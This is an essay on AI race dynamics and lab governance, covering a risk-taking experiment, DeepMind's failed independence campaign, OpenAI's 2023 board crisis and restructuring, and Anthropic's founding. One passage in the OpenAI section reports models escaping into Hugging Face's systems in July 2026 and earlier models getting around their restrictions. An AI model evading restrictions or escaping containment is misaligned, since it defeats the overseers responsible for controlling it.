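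The player who was ahead at the end won a prize but could then suffer a setback. According to *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), which repeats the game with language models as players, a setback wiped out everything the player had earned. The chance of a setback rose with the number of times the player had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent depending on the player's group.

Fernández Domingos and Han registered their main predictions in advance, and the data did not support them. Players chose Unsafe about as often with a 90 per cent maximum as with 60 per cent, and their general attitude to risk did not predict their choices. The finding in the title comes from an exploratory analysis of 2,888 choices by 338 players from 172 pairs. Researchers can usually find some pattern this way, so the finding needs to be confirmed in a second experiment.

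The clearest pattern was that players tended to copy their opponents. After an opponent chose Unsafe, the odds that a player would do the same were 1.8 to 1.9 times as high. For a player who otherwise had a 50 per cent chance of choosing Unsafe, that raises the chance to about 65 per cent.

Falling behind had a smaller and less certain effect. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step a player was behind raised his odds of choosing Unsafe by about a third in one version of the analysis and about a quarter in another. Chance alone would produce effects that large about 5 and 11 per cent of the time, respectively. But among players who had just chosen Unsafe themselves, those further ahead were estimated to be slightly more likely to choose it again.

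The experiment is thus weak evidence that laggards drive the speed of the race and better evidence that players copy each other's caution as well as their recklessness. If company heads behave similarly, a leader who slows down may prompt rivals to slow down too. But a setback in the game hurt only the player who had taken the risks, so the experiment doesn't show how people behave when one player's gamble may ruin both. The participants also weren't running companies with investors to satisfy.

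### Is there a race to win?

Investors normally wait when an outcome is very uncertain. Yet, as Tan points out in *The Suicide Region*, the United States and China are investing in AI faster while acknowledging that it could cause a global catastrophe. The usual justification is that losing would be worse, but Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue in *Against racing to AGI* that racing is not in any country's interest, including the winner's.

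They say the case for racing rests on four assumptions: that AGI is feasible soon; that the first country to control it gains a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough power to dominate all others; that a country's security depends on who gets that advantage; and that some other country is already racing or soon will be.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that even if all four are true, racing endangers the country that does it. Hurried developers are more likely to lose control of their systems, and whoever controls a successful one may misuse it. A rival that expects to lose, and believes that losing means permanent subjection, also has a reason to start a war before it loses.

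They then question whether AGI would give one country a decisive advantage, and whether others are racing at all. They accept that racing may make sense against an opponent who is certain to race, but they think such certainty is implausible and that a country's own conduct affects what its opponent does. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, add that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human.

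Arbel and Tokson argue that AI competition, unlike the race to the Moon, has no finish line. A country that is ahead this year may be behind next year. They think it could make its lead permanent only by conquering its rival, crippling it or threatening it with destruction. Otherwise the rival will catch up, because knowledge about AI leaks out. In 2017 Google published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google. More recently, Anthropic reported that three Chinese companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its models as training data for their own. Arbel and Tokson acknowledge that leads in stealth aircraft and chip-making machines have lasted for decades, but those depend on factories and manufacturing know-how that are much harder to copy.

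In Armstrong and colleagues' model, leaks would have two opposing effects on a front-runner's room for caution. They would reduce it by shortening her lead, and increase it by lowering enmity, since losing would be less serious for rivals who could soon catch up. If leaks halved both her lead and the enmity, her safety level would not change. In Gan's model, labs that published every finding immediately would slow to the pace of the common rule, because none could get ahead. Real leaks are slower than immediate publication, so some reason to race remains.

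The lack of a finish line is also less reassuring to companies than to countries, because a company that falls a year behind in AI may run out of money, while a country like China will still exist.

People who expect a decisive advantage reply that AI differs from earlier technologies because it can help to improve itself. If AI systems can do the work of AI researchers, a lead of a few months might grow too quickly for anyone to catch up. The leading country might then be able to find its enemy's missile submarines or build a working missile defence, leaving the enemy without a nuclear deterrent. Leopold Aschenbrenner, whose 2024 essay reportedly influenced policy circles in Washington, predicted that superintelligence would give "a decisive economic and military advantage". *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes him calling the hope of a safety treaty "fanciful". Supporters of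 racing also argue that slowing down does little for safety, since alignment researchers need advanced models to study and may soon need them as assistants.

Arbel and Tokson answer that self-improvement would produce a lasting lead only if its returns kept compounding. They expect shortages of chips and electricity to slow it, and rivals to catch up once their own systems begin to improve themselves. Rendall and colleagues cite the political scientist James Fearon, who thinks countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even against superintelligence. The nearest precedent supports these doubts, since the United States did not gain control over the Soviet Union during its four years as the only country with atomic bombs. The precedent is not conclusive, however, because atomic bombs, unlike self-improving AI, could not design their own successors.

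A decisive advantage would make losing much worse, and so push enmity towards 1 or beyond. On Armstrong and colleagues' formula, a front-runner with a short lead could then take hardly any precautions without risking her lead, even though her advantage would be worthless if she could not control the system. Anyone who expects such an advantage therefore has a strong reason to make losing less frightening for rivals, such as by promising to share the benefits. Nobody could enforce that promise against a winner who dominated everyone else, so it would have to bind her before she won.

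## DeepMind's attempt to win independence from Google, 2014–2023

DeepMind's founders tried to bind Google, their parent company and the likely winner of the AI race, years before anyone had won. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman started DeepMind in London in 2010, when few people thought AGI was worth attempting. Hassabis and Legg had bonded over a lecture in which Legg predicted that by about 2030 AI systems would be cleverer than people and might begin to threaten them. *The Infinity Machine*, Mallaby's (2026) biography of Hassabis, describes Hassabis's hope of gathering the best researchers in one secluded team, like the Manhattan Project. A team with no competitors to stay ahead of (followers, in Armstrong and colleagues' terms) could have been as careful as it liked.

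### What Google agreed to in 2014

By late 2012 Peter Thiel, an early backer, had stopped putting money into DeepMind, and Hassabis disliked spending his time raising more. Google, Facebook and Elon Musk all tried to buy the company. According to a *Book review* of Mallaby's biography on the online forum LessWrong, Facebook offered more than Google, but Hassabis concluded that Mark Zuckerberg did not see why AI mattered more than virtual reality or 3D printing. He chose Google mainly because it could credibly promise enough compute, the processing power needed to train AI systems. Google paid an estimated $650 million, according to ITPro's *DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis steps aside amid Google leadership shake-up*.

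The founders also asked Google to promise that it would not use DeepMind's AI for military purposes and that an ethics committee separate from Google's corporate leadership would oversee the technology. The journalist Hal Hodson reported in *DeepMind and Google* (2019) that lawyers had drawn up an Ethics and Safety Review Agreement giving an ethics board control of any AGI that DeepMind built.

Hassabis had more bargaining power over Google before the sale than he ever did again, because he and his investors still owned DeepMind and other buyers wanted it. Once Google owned it, the founders could rely on Google's promises only as far as they could enforce them. An agreement about AGI also leaves open who decides when AGI has arrived, gives an ethics board little to do until then, and is useless if the board doesn't meet.

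### One meeting at SpaceX

The board met once, in August 2015, at the headquarters of Musk's rocket company SpaceX. Musk and LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman attended and heard DeepMind's plans. That December, Musk and Sam Altman launched OpenAI as a rival to Google, with Hoffman among its backers. Mallaby writes that Musk and Hoffman used what they had heard to "double-cross" Hassabis.

The meeting probably did not lead to OpenAI's founding. Musk had been bitter since DeepMind rejected his bid, and emails that later came out in court show that Altman proposed a new AI lab to him in May 2015, three months before the board met. Altman argued that if someone was going to build advanced AI, it would be better if Google did not get there first. The sale to Google, which was meant to give DeepMind the resources to build AI safely, had given others a reason to compete with it.

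The episode shows a practical difficulty with outside oversight. People who understand AI well enough to judge a lab's plans, and are rich or prominent enough to influence its owner, may also be able to start a competitor. Musk and Hoffman had the decisive advantage at this stage because they could fund a second lab and DeepMind had no leverage over them. After that, Google had little reason to invite more outsiders, and Hassabis could no longer hope for a single team.

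### Project Mario

When Google reorganised itself under a new parent company, Alphabet, DeepMind had a chance to ask for a different place in the group. From 2016 to 2019, Hassabis campaigned secretly for independent oversight, an effort known as Project Mario. Mallaby told Goldsmith, in *The Many Challenges of AI Safety*, that the campaign was necessary because Google had "kind of reneged" on the terms of the sale.

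One plan was for a board with three members from DeepMind, three from Alphabet and three independents. Neither company could have outvoted the other without at least two of the independents, so Alphabet would have lost the final say over a business it owned and funded. Although the board could have stopped dangerous projects, Alphabet would still have controlled the money and could have refused to fund safe ones.

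DeepMind's leaders also proposed turning the lab into a "global interest company", which would serve the world's interests as well as Alphabet's. Slashdot's *Google Unit DeepMind Tried and Failed to Win AI Autonomy From Parent* (2021) quotes a Wall Street Journal report that the founders had considered a legal structure used by non-profit groups, because they thought no single company should control such powerful AI. British charities are often companies without shares, so nobody can buy control of them. But Alphabet already owned DeepMind's shares, and only Alphabet could agree to give up those shares or the powers that came with them.

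The founders therefore drew up a $5 billion plan to leave Google, and Hoffman pledged $1 billion of the money despite the events of 2015. Axios' *How Google DeepMind is winning the AI financing race* (2026) says that lawyers and bankers worked for three years to push Google to let DeepMind go.

The threat was weak because Google owned DeepMind's name, software and research, so the founders could take only themselves and anyone willing to follow them. Researchers who followed would have had to resign from well-paid jobs to join a start-up that lacked four-fifths of its funding. They would also have lost access to Google's computers. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in March 2016, ran on chips that Google had designed for its own use and did not yet rent to outsiders.

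Only staff loyalty might have changed this. If most of the leading researchers had been ready to go, Google would have been left with an expensive company without the people who made it valuable. But Hassabis could hardly find out how many would follow him while keeping the campaign secret. He cared so much about secrecy that when Mallaby learned of Project Mario from other people, DeepMind's general counsel tried to tell Mallaby he could not publish it. Google could also doubt that Hassabis wanted to leave, because he had sold the company partly to escape fundraising and leaving would have meant raising billions.

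If the talks failed, Google would keep DeepMind as it was, while the founders would have to give in or start again. Google could therefore let the talks drag on.

In 2018 DeepMind and Alphabet nevertheless got as far as a term sheet, an outline of a deal that is usually not binding. It provided DeepMind with $15 billion over ten years. Alphabet was presumably willing to discuss such a sum because it feared losing Hassabis and his best people, so the threat to leave had some force. But the deal would still have left DeepMind relying on Alphabet's money for a decade.

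DeepMind and Google never completed the deal. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, clashed with Hassabis around 2017 and took a more short-term view of AI than Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, according to *Book review*. Page and Brin were by then too detached from the business to counter him. In December 2019 Pichai replaced Page as head of Alphabet. The same month Suleyman, who had pressed hardest for an ethics board, announced he was leaving DeepMind for a policy job at Google. Mallaby says the campaign "kind of fades away" after 2019.

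### From the end of the talks to the merger

In April 2021 Hassabis told his staff on a video call that the negotiations were over. An ethics board would review DeepMind's research and its uses, but senior Google executives would fill most of the seats. When it bought DeepMind in 2014, Google had promised a committee separate from those executives.

DeepMind still had a lot of research freedom. Google's money let its scientists work on problems with no obvious commercial return, such as predicting the shapes of proteins. AlphaFold, the system they built to do this, won Hassabis a share of a Nobel prize in 2024. The scientists could also take their time turning research into products. Until late 2022, the leading AI companies were generally cautious about releasing new models.

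This period ended when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. *Book review* says OpenAI rushed the release because of a false rumour that Anthropic was about to release a similar product. Mallaby writes that once consumers had embraced ChatGPT, "the incentives for gradualism crumbled". Five months later Hassabis told him, "This is wartime", and complained about the aggressive challenge from OpenAI and Microsoft.

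On 20 April 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI research group. *Playing catch up in A.I., Google merges its DeepMind and Brain research* (Alba and Love, 2023) describes the merger as Google's latest move to keep from falling behind. The stated aim was to "significantly accelerate" progress. Hassabis took charge of the combined unit, Google DeepMind. He now had more researchers and responsibility for Google's most important AI models, but no realistic prospect of separating from Google. DeepMind could not have refused the merger, because it had never obtained any power that Google had to respect.

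### Would independence have helped?

Independence would have made little difference if DeepMind could not afford to compete. Its 2019 accounts show a loss of about £477 million on revenue of £266 million, all of it from other Alphabet companies. Its costs were therefore around £740 million, or roughly $950 million. At that rate, the $5 billion in the walk-away plan would have lasted about five years if the founders had raised all of it and a cloud provider had charged them no more for compute than Google did.

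That might have been enough for the first part of the race. OpenAI built GPT-3, the language model that preceded ChatGPT, largely with the $1 billion Microsoft invested in 2019. DeepMind had more famous researchers and better results to show investors. *Book review* argues that OpenAI and Anthropic have since shown that an independent lab could raise enough money, though with difficulty.

The walk-away fund would not have supported an independent DeepMind for long. OpenAI projected a loss of $14 billion for 2026, and the whole fund would have covered about four months of losses at that rate. Even the $15 billion on the 2018 term sheet, meant to last ten years, would have covered little more than one year. DeepMind would have needed a rich partner by about 2023, as its rivals did. Google itself might have been willing to be that partner. Engadget's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping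 down* (2026) reports that Google plans to invest up to $40 billion in Anthropic, $30 billion of it only if Anthropic meets performance milestones.

A lab that relies on an investor in this way is still freer than a subsidiary, because an investor without control cannot merge the lab with another team or appoint its head. Anthropic was able to refuse the Pentagon's terms in 2026, while Google, one of its main investors, accepted a military contract that covered DeepMind's models.

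But independence would also have brought new pressures. Hassabis told Axios at Davos that he felt no immediate pressure to make "knee-jerk decisions" about advertising, which OpenAI was already testing as it prepared to sell shares. Google DeepMind was then the only major AI lab not pursuing a share sale. If DeepMind had needed to cover its own costs, Hassabis might have released products sooner. An independent DeepMind would also have added a competitor if Google had built up Brain to replace it, and in most of the models of AI races, adding a team makes every team less careful.

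Independence might have let Hassabis refuse military work or keep a real ethics board, because those decisions depend mainly on who has authority inside the company. It would have helped him much less in slowing down after ChatGPT, because he would have faced the same rivals with less money.

### Verdicts on Hassabis

The historian Ferguson (2026) judges the sale most harshly in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*. Ferguson thinks Hassabis might have been the Oppenheimer of a modern Manhattan Project, but that he "sold out cheaply to Google and from that moment lost his autonomy". The price does look low now, and Hassabis turned down a higher offer because he cared more about compute and the buyer's understanding of AI. Ferguson is right that Hassabis lost legal control, but too sweeping about the rest of his autonomy. For eight years after the sale, Hassabis had more freedom over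 what to research than most heads of independent companies, though he had no way to keep that freedom once Google needed something different from him.

Oppenheimer is also an odd model for a leader with autonomy, because he had little influence over the hydrogen bomb decision. Mallaby draws a different lesson from a similar comparison. He tells Goldsmith that scientists tend to believe they can control their inventions, and that Hassabis came to admit his own hope of doing so "hasn't worked".

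Hassabis defends his decision to stay by saying that if he is part of Google's team and understands the pressures on the company, he has a seat at the table and can argue for safety when it counts. Mallaby calls this a "flimsy scaffolding of reassurance for an alarmed world". The public has to trust that Hassabis will speak up, that Google will listen and that he will keep his seat, and it cannot check any of this. The ethics board that DeepMind asked for in 2014 would not have required the same trust, at least if its independent members had had real votes and been free to report what they saw.

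There is some evidence that Hassabis used his position for safety. In 2023 he suggested to Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, that Britain hold international talks on AI safety and invite China. Sunak hosted such a meeting that November. Hassabis did not publicise his role, which Mallaby learned about from Sunak's advisers. Staying at Google probably helped, because a prime minister was more likely to take the idea from the head of a leading lab than from a professor. However, Hassabis was using his standing outside the company instead of his influence within it.

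His influence on Google's own conduct is harder to find. Google now supplies AI to the military and publishes models that anyone can download and alter, which Hassabis considers dangerous because nobody can recall them. A former employee writes in *Why I left Google DeepMind* that he sent Hassabis a proposal on military uses of AI, which Hassabis passed to senior policy staff. He says it then languished until Google signed a deal with the Pentagon. This is only his side of the story, and he resigned over the result. Hassabis may also have won arguments in private, but outsiders can't check a defence that relies on them.

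Mallaby is more sympathetic to Hassabis's decision to stay. He thinks that if Hassabis had quit to become a professor, the race would have gone on and the world would have been no safer. Rotblat's departure from Los Alamos supports this view. But Hassabis could also have tried to leave with some of his staff, as he had planned, or made his dispute with Google public. Going public might have got him fired, but it would also have let employees and politicians take his side while Google still feared losing him.

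Hassabis passes the actor test because few founders would have spent three years trying to put limits on their own company. But he fails the action test, because Google ended up with the same control as if he had never tried.

In August 2026 Hassabis gave up running Google DeepMind to become its chairman and Alphabet's chief scientist. Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026) quotes him as saying that AGI was "close at hand" and that he wanted time to influence what came next. Koray Kavukcuoglu, who took over the unit's daily work, reports directly to Pichai and promised staff "absolute intention and velocity". Hassabis may have more time to persuade Pichai, but he no longer decides when a model is ready, during what he considers the most important moment in the technology's history.

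The same day, Google's chief scientist Jeff Dean left with three colleagues to start Discovery Loop, a public benefit corporation, which means its directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. Dean said the company might make decisions that were not purely in its financial interest. Google agreed to invest and to supply computing power, much as the DeepMind founders had once hoped it would do for them. But Hassabis had asked Google to give up control of a company it already owned, whereas Dean was starting a new one in which Google could gain a stake.

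## OpenAI's board and the limits of formal control, 2015–2026

Sam Altman, Elon Musk and their co-founders set up OpenAI as a nonprofit in December 2015, partly because nobody can own a nonprofit. Its mission was to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity, and its directors owed their duties to this mission instead of answering to shareholders, as company directors normally do. The founders registered OpenAI in Delaware, where the state attorney general represents the beneficiaries of nonprofits. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), OpenAI's beneficiaries are "all of humanity".

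OpenAI's 2018 charter promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start helping. A typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". In Armstrong and colleagues' terms, OpenAI was promising to have almost no enmity towards a careful rival, which would have let that rival be more careful still. But the charter left OpenAI to judge whether a rival was close enough and careful enough. It also said that OpenAI had to be "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities", because policy work and advocacy would not be enough, which committed OpenAI to staying near the front of the race until such a rival emerged.

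### Paying for a place at the front

Staying near the front of AI development soon cost more than donors would give. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, testified in 2026 that OpenAI spent $30 million on computing power in 2017 and now spends $50 billion a year, according to AFP's *Elon Musk 'was going to hit me,' OpenAI executive says at trial* (2026). Musk gave $38 million in total. In 2017 the founders discussed adding a for-profit company, but Musk wanted to control it and the others refused. He left in February 2018. Brockman says Musk told the staff that he would pursue AI at Tesla without regard for safety, because it was pointless for the "sheep" to insist on safety if the "wolves" did not. Brockman gave this account while Musk was suing him, so it may not be fair.

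In 2019 OpenAI created a "capped-profit" company under the nonprofit's control. The first investors could earn up to 100 times their money, and anything above that would go to the nonprofit. TechCrunch pointed out that a $10 million investment would have to return $1 billion before the cap applied. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* later explained that the cap was meant to reduce the temptation to deploy something "potentially catastrophically dangerous" for profit, but a cap that high leaves most of the temptation in place. The Economist reported in 2023 that the cap would also rise by 20 per cent a year from 2025, doubling about every four years.

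Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) reports Altman's testimony that a for-profit structure was the only way to raise enough money. He is probably right, if the aim is to train frontier models. Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI, testified that so much computing power was "not necessarily needed to achieve the mission" (Piedmont Exedra). OpenAI could have tried to make AGI go well through research and advocacy alone, but it had rejected that course in its charter. That choice led it to need capital and to depend on Microsoft, which supplied money and computers, and on employees who expected to get rich from their shares.

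### Five days in November 2023

By November 2023, four of the six members of OpenAI's board had lost confidence in Altman. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, had been thinking about his concerns for about a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. Helen Toner learned from screenshots on Twitter that OpenAI had released ChatGPT, as Lopatto (2026) reported from the trial. Tasha McCauley said the directors lacked a "high degree of confidence that we were informed", according to Courthouse News' *AI safety gets spotlight in Musk OpenAI feud*. The fourth was Adam D'Angelo, head of the question-and-answer site Quora.

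On Friday 17 November the four dismissed Altman on a video call and removed Brockman as chairman. They announced that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", but gave no examples. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive. Microsoft, which had by then committed about $13 billion, found out minutes before the public. Brockman resigned that evening, as did three senior researchers, including Jakub Pachocki, now OpenAI's chief scientist.

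On Saturday the chief operating officer told staff that Altman's firing was caused by a breakdown in communication, not by wrongdoing or safety concerns. Investors began pressing for Altman's return. Employees had money at stake too, because a group led by the investment firm Thrive Capital was about to buy some of their shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. Without Altman, the sale might not go ahead.

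Altman came to the office on Sunday to negotiate, but the talks failed. Murati wanted him back, so the board replaced her with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video site Twitch. According to press reports, the directors also asked Dario Amodei whether he would merge Anthropic with OpenAI and run both, and he declined. This was the closest OpenAI has come to joining with a safety-conscious rival, though the directors were seeking a rescue rather than applying the charter. Shortly before midnight, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that he was hiring Altman and Brockman to lead a new AI team.

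On Monday OpenAI's employees published a letter threatening to follow Altman to Microsoft unless the board resigned. They said Microsoft had assured them it had jobs for everyone. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed, including Sutskever, who said he deeply regretted his part in the dismissal.

Late on Tuesday the board gave in. Altman returned as chief executive, and Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. The departing directors won some concessions. D'Angelo kept his seat, Altman and Brockman did not regain theirs, and Altman accepted an outside investigation. He rejoined the board the following March, after the investigation ended.

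### What the directors could not order

The four directors had the legal authority they needed. They were a majority of the six-member board, no shareholder could overrule them, and Microsoft had no vote. If they had refused to resign, removing them would have been very hard. But they could not make anyone work for the chief executive they appointed.

Hassabis had faced the opposite problem at DeepMind, where he had no legal power over Google and his researchers had a lot to lose by leaving with him. OpenAI's staff risked much less by following Altman. Microsoft had offered them jobs, owned the computers they used and had rights to much of OpenAI's technology, so they could have resumed their work within weeks.

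In their letter, the employees accused the board of saying that letting the company be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission". This could be true in principle, since a board with a duty to humanity should close the company if its work becomes too dangerous. Obsolete's *Four Predictions About OpenAI's Plans To Retain Nonprofit Control* makes a similar point in discussing Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, who reportedly told Toner that she had violated her duties by voting to dismiss Altman. But closing OpenAI would not have stopped the work if the staff had moved to Microsoft, whose directors had no such duty. A board that held firm would therefore have passed the action test on who ran OpenAI, but probably not on how quickly anyone built AGI.

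The dismissal itself passes the actor test. Three directors had left earlier in 2023. If all three had stayed, the four votes to remove Altman would not have been a majority.

### Was the board powerless or unprepared?

The directors' defenders think the board was right about Altman but lost to financial pressure. Later testimony partly supports the directors' complaint about him. Murati, who had signed the employees' letter, said under oath that Altman had once told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip an internal safety review. Asked whether he was telling the truth, she answered "no" (Harrison Dupré, *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting*, 2026). But she also said that she had wanted him to stay and had feared "the company completely blowing up" (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,'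 distrust*, 2026). One can believe both that Altman misled people and that dismissing him was a mistake.

Others blame the board's poor preparation. The directors had not found a lasting successor, warned Microsoft, or won over Murati, who shared many of their concerns. She and others pressed them for a fuller justification. Toner has since explained that Altman would have done everything he could to stop them if he had known what they were planning. That explains why they surprised him on Friday, but not why they still gave no examples on Saturday.

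A fuller explanation might not have been enough to keep Altman out, since several of the directors' complaints have now come out in court and he still runs the company. But specific examples would probably have mattered more on that first weekend, when employees were deciding whom to believe.

A third view is that the staff and investors were a legitimate check on four people who nearly destroyed a company without saying why. The staff knew Altman and the technology better than most of the directors. However, it is hard to tell how many signed the letter out of conviction, because they were about to sell shares and their colleagues could see who had not signed. The nonprofit was also supposed to protect people outside the company, whom neither the staff nor the investors represented.

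The board's poor preparation explains much of what happened that week, but even a well-prepared board would have had to persuade people who had a lot of money at stake. Because the staff could leave, the directors needed enough of them on their side before acting.

Altman's dismissal in November 2023 is also weak evidence about whether a board can slow an AI company down. Shear said the board had not dismissed him over a specific disagreement about safety. WilmerHale, the outside law firm that investigated, attributed the dismissal to a loss of trust, not to concerns about safety or the pace of development. Distrust and safety concerns are hard to separate, because part-time directors judge a company's risks mostly by what its managers tell them. But a board that tried to stop a model the company's own researchers thought dangerous might get much more support than these directors did.

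### A fifth of the computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI had promised that over four years it would devote 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured so far to superalignment, or research on controlling AI much more capable than people. The promise looked easy to check. Sutskever and the researcher Jan Leike would lead the team.

The promise was for a fifth of the computing power OpenAI had in July 2023, so it would shrink as a share of the total as OpenAI added more. If the total tripled every year, the promised amount would be less than 1 per cent of it three years later. People familiar with the team told reporters that OpenAI repeatedly turned down the team's requests and never gave it even that amount. Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, and Leike wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI then broke up the team. Campbell left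 at the end of the year, after OpenAI had disbanded a second safety team.

The promise did not bind OpenAI, which published no schedule, appointed no outside auditor and faced no penalty for breaking it. The researchers could protest by leaving, but this deprived the company of the people most likely to press for caution. Leike went to Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees had founded in 2021, while Sutskever started Safe Superintelligence and Murati started Thinking Machines Lab. By adding competitors to the race, these departures may have increased the danger that some of OpenAI's founders wanted to reduce.

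### What the attorneys general secured

In 2024 OpenAI proposed a restructuring that would have ended the nonprofit's control of the business. Investors wanted the profit caps removed and had a strong bargaining position. Obsolete suggests OpenAI might have had to repay them $26.6 billion if they had not accepted the new structure. Kathy Jennings, Delaware's attorney general, began a review that October and worked with her California counterpart, Rob Bonta. In May 2025 OpenAI agreed to keep the nonprofit in charge.

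OpenAI completed the restructuring in October 2025. The business became a public benefit corporation with no cap on profits, and the nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation. CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) puts the foundation's stake at about 26 per cent, worth $130 billion. By September 2026 the stake had probably fallen to about 22 per cent but was worth around $190 billion, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a group of lawyers and AI safety advocates who consider the restructuring a major loss for the public. The foundation can do a lot of good with that money, but it will have more to give away if the company grows quickly.

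California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) sets out the main conditions:

- The foundation alone appoints the company's directors, and can remove them.
- On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission, and not shareholders' financial interests.
- The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt a model's release, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it.
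- The committee's chair may not sit on the company's board but can attend all its meetings.
- The foundation must give the attorney general 21 days' notice before agreeing to a change in the company's control or mission.

Google could ignore its promises to DeepMind because nobody outside the company could enforce them. Two state attorneys general can enforce OpenAI's promises, which is a real improvement, and they used their power to protect restraint when the company and its investors wanted fewer limits. But the duty to put the mission ahead of shareholders, which once covered everything the nonprofit controlled, now binds the company's directors only on safety and security. OpenAI has not published its definitions of those terms. The attorneys general also cannot give the foundation the loyalty of the staff, which the 2023 board lacked.

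The company must also publish the charter, which still contains the promise to stop competing and assist a rival. But OpenAI left the promise out of a new set of principles in April 2026 (Euronews, 2026). *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026) reports that the company had also removed the word "safely" from its mission statement. Altman expects to have an internal system he would call AGI by the end of 2026. If AGI is that close, a rival could soon meet the charter's two-year trigger, but OpenAI has not explained how it would decide whether one had.

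### Musk's lawsuit

Musk sued in 2024, arguing that Altman and Brockman had broken their promise to keep OpenAI a nonprofit. He asked the court to remove both men, undo the restructuring and make OpenAI pay its nonprofit more than $130 billion (Gold and Delouya, *Musk loses case against OpenAI*, 2026). OpenAI replied that he had wanted a for-profit himself and was now trying to harm a competitor. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers remarked that Musk, despite talking about AI's risks, was "creating a company that is in the exact same space" (AP, *Worries about AI's risks to humanity loom over the trial*, 2026).

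On 18 May 2026 an advisory jury took less than two hours to find that Musk had missed the three-year deadline for suing OpenAI, and the judge dismissed his claims. Musk said he would appeal. Nobody ruled on whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission, as he complains in CBS News' *Jury unanimously dismisses Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*. The attorneys general therefore remain the most plausible enforcers of OpenAI's duty to humanity. But the trial forced directors and executives to answer questions under oath, including about the committee that is supposed to stop dangerous releases.

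### Has the committee ever stopped a release?

The Safety and Security Committee has delayed at least two models, but there is no public evidence that it has ever blocked one permanently. OpenAI set it up in May 2024, the month Sutskever and Leike left, and Altman was a member until that September. The Decoder reported then that the committee had four members and could, along with the full board, delay a release until OpenAI had dealt with safety concerns. In November 2025 its chair, Carnegie Mellon computer scientist Zico Kolter, would not tell Fortune (2025) whether it had ever halted or changed a release.

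He was more forthcoming under oath in May 2026. Not For Private Gain quotes him as saying that "there were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models", and that requests for more information had caused other delays. He added that nobody had pushed back. This may mean that OpenAI's managers accept the committee's authority, or that the committee has only asked for delays they could easily accept. OpenAI has not said which models the committee delayed, for how long or why, so we can't tell which explanation is right.

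The escape of OpenAI's models into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026 revealed a possible gap in the committee's powers. Its power to halt releases could not stop a prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. The committee also oversees how OpenAI develops models, but it is unclear whether anyone told it about earlier incidents in which models had got around their restrictions. On 27 June, OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity to the evaluation and advised that stopping it "was not required".

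OpenAI paused some training and held back a model later that year, but it is unclear whether the committee had any part in these decisions. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains the delays to that model without mentioning the committee. In CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, the company's head of safety systems explains why it withheld GPT-6.1 Astra.

The committee may also lack the people to do its job. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the foundation employs anyone to help it oversee the company, and the committee's members are part-time directors. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the company "ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization". At the time of Not For Private Gain's report, all of the foundation's directors except Kolter also sat on the company's board, so they would have to overrule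 decisions they may have helped make. Six of the ten also had commercial ties to OpenAI or its market.

In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, who led OpenAI's alignment research from 2017 to 2021, to its board and to the committee. He will attend the company's board meetings without a vote. His appointment gives the foundation a second director who does not sit on the company's board, as the attorneys general required. It should also make the committee harder to mislead, because he can judge technical claims for himself. But he can judge only what the company shows him, and the 2023 directors complained that Altman had withheld information from them.

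## Anthropic's trust and its promise to pause, 2021–2026

Anthropic's seven founders left OpenAI in 2020 and started the company in 2021. They kept OpenAI's assumption that a company must be at the frontier to influence how AI develops. They think a cautious company at the frontier can study the most advanced models, show rivals which safeguards are affordable, and speak to lawmakers with some authority. In its share prospectus, quoted in The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*, Anthropic claims to have a culture in which "frontier AI capability and safety are mutually reinforcing".

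But the founders also gave OpenAI and Google another competitor, which in most models of AI races makes every team less careful. Anthropic may have had this effect before it released anything, if a false rumour about its plans hurried the release of ChatGPT. The prospectus adds to the worry. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi writes that Anthropic's core business plan is to have AI systems improve themselves, and that it tells investors it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't manage this.

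There is some evidence that rivals follow Anthropic's example. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) tied stronger safeguards to more capable models. OpenAI published a safety framework three months later, and Google DeepMind published one the following May. However, the British government was asking all the leading developers for such policies at about the same time, so Anthropic's example was not the only influence.

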